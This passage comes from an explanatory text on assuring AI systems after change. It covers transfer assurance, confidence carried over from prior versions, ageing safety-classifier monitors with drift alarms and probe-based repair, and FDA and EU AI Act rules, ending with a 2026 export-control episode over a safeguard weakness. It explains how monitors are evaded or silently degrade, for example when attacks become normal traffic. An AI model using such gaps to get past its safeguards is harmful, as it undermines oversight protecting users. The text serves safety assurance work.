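*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the model itself changes. Under current practice, a developer who retrains a component has to repeat the whole assurance process. The paper proposes keeping part of the assurance case fixed and re-assessing the rest. The term "transfer assurance" comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a trained network and retrain others on new data.

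The process has three stages. In the first, the developer writes the assurance case and turns its assumptions into monitors. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should raise an alarm when a child speaks. The second stage starts when such an alarm sounds or when the developer wants to change the system. People assess which parts of the case the change affects and write a change impact report. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining it. In the third stage, they retrain the system if necessary, redo the affected parts of the case and update the monitors.

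Picardi and colleagues present this as a concept and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. Assurance is difficult because the network's output depends on all its layers together, so fixing some of them doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. Picardi and colleagues warn that even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects.

A wrapped system suits the method better. If a patch acts only on the output, the base model's results for single requests can stay fixed while the developer re-assesses the filter. Editing the system prompt removes this advantage and puts the developer in much the same position as someone who has retrained part of a network.

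### Credit from an earlier version

A developer may have a long record for an old version and good reason to believe that the new one is better. The simplest way to use the record is to add the developer's doubts about the two versions. If the developer is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The developer can then be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure rate is also below 1 in 1,000.

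It's harder to combine that record with tests of the new version. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) give a conservative method for doing so in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. They warn that updating an assessor's beliefs about the old system with tests of the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better.

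An invented case shows why. The limit is 1 failure in 1,000 requests. From the old version's record, the developer gives a 90% chance that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 and a 10% chance that it has a serious fault and fails on 1 in 100. The new version is certainly no worse, and it passes 500 test requests without a failure. The remaining doubt depends on what the developer assumes about the faulty case:

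| If the serious fault was present, the new version fails on | Chance that it passes all 500 tests | Remaining doubt that it meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, like the old version | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 500, a partial improvement | 37% | 5% |

The doubt is about 50 times as large in the second row, although the new version is better there. A partial improvement makes the fault harder to find in 500 tests but does not bring the failure rate below the limit. A developer who carried over the old beliefs would claim 99.9% confidence when only 95% was justified.

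For a fixed base model, the developer can often check the belief that the new version is better by replaying the same stored failures through both monitors and counting the answers that the old one stopped but the new one misses. If the patch only adds a filter with a harmless refusal, and doesn't interfere with the existing monitor, the new version can't deliver more harm on single requests. The developer then doesn't have to allow separately for doubt about the belief, but still needs new tests to set a limit on how much better the new version is.

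### Monitors that age

A monitor can also become less effective when nobody changes it, because users adopt new slang, ask about new events or find new ways around it. The assumption that real requests resemble the test requests then no longer holds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to detect this from the monitor's scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and reference scores. If 90% of the reference scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest 100 are, the gap is at least 0.3.

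Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, this method raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of trials. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 requests after the change on average. Most of the changes replaced harmless requests with mainly harmful ones, which is more abrupt than most real drift. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real product's, unless the developer recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic. The study's automatic correction also often failed, so an alarm is better used as a reason to collect new failures.

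In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to correct an ageing classifier without retraining it. They add two small probes that read its internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict has missed something, and the other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is a false block. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right by the probe's estimate, the system reverses it. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. The share of safe items blocked fell by up to 5.3 percentage points in some combinations and rose by up to 7.0 in others.

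The system also uses these estimates to raise an alarm. After an alarm, the developer labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair passes if neither the share of unsafe items caught nor the share of safe items blocked is more than 5 points worse than before the drift. The developer can make up to four attempts before having to retrain the classifier.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added items from a new category of harm to ordinary traffic, until they made up 30% of it. The alarm sounded in all 100 of these runs, ten for each of ten categories. It also sounded in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed. When there was a new category, the alarm typically sounded once that category had reached 11.5% of traffic, after about 420 of its items had arrived. That may be soon enough for common insults, but it is far too late for nerve-agent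 recipes, so a developer can't rely on drift alarms for rare and severe harms.

The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels, but the new probe caught a larger share of unsafe items than the old one in only 44 of those 79. When several new categories arrived one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm. Earlier attacks had become part of the traffic that the system treated as normal. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so nobody could tell how much harm was getting through. Sandoval and Topcu tested the full repair process on only one classifier, with simulated drift.

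For an assurance case, each repair is a patch to the monitor and needs the same procedure. The chat product's monitor must stop at least 93% of usable answers, so the 5-point tolerance would be too loose, because it would let coverage fall from 96% to 91%. The developer should also compare every repair with the original requirement, because if each repair only had to come within 5 points of the previous one, four repairs could lower coverage by 20 points. Random audits of allowed traffic should continue even when no alarm sounds. For rare harms, the developer also has to collect new failures from the base model.

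### How regulators treat a change

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, through a *predetermined change control plan*. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For many devices, a change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rules apply to the device as a whole, so they can cover a new alarm threshold as well as a retrained model.

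An AI developer could write a similar plan for a monitor. It might allow the team to move the threshold within a stated range, as long as the monitor still passes a test on sealed failures and blocks at most 2% of harmless traffic. Any other change would need a new review.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. An unplanned change to a safeguard can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. Changing the weights may not require one if the provider planned the change.

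Many general chat products are not high-risk systems under the Act, which has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Their indicative threshold is a modification that takes one third of the computing power used to train the original. A prompt or an ordinary filter involves no further training of the model, and training an adapter takes very little computing power. But an adapter can change the model's response to any request, so the threshold doesn't show which test results still hold.

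On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a safeguard weakness. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls by 30 June, after Anthropic had built the new classifier and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic has since promised to give the government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks for independent testing.
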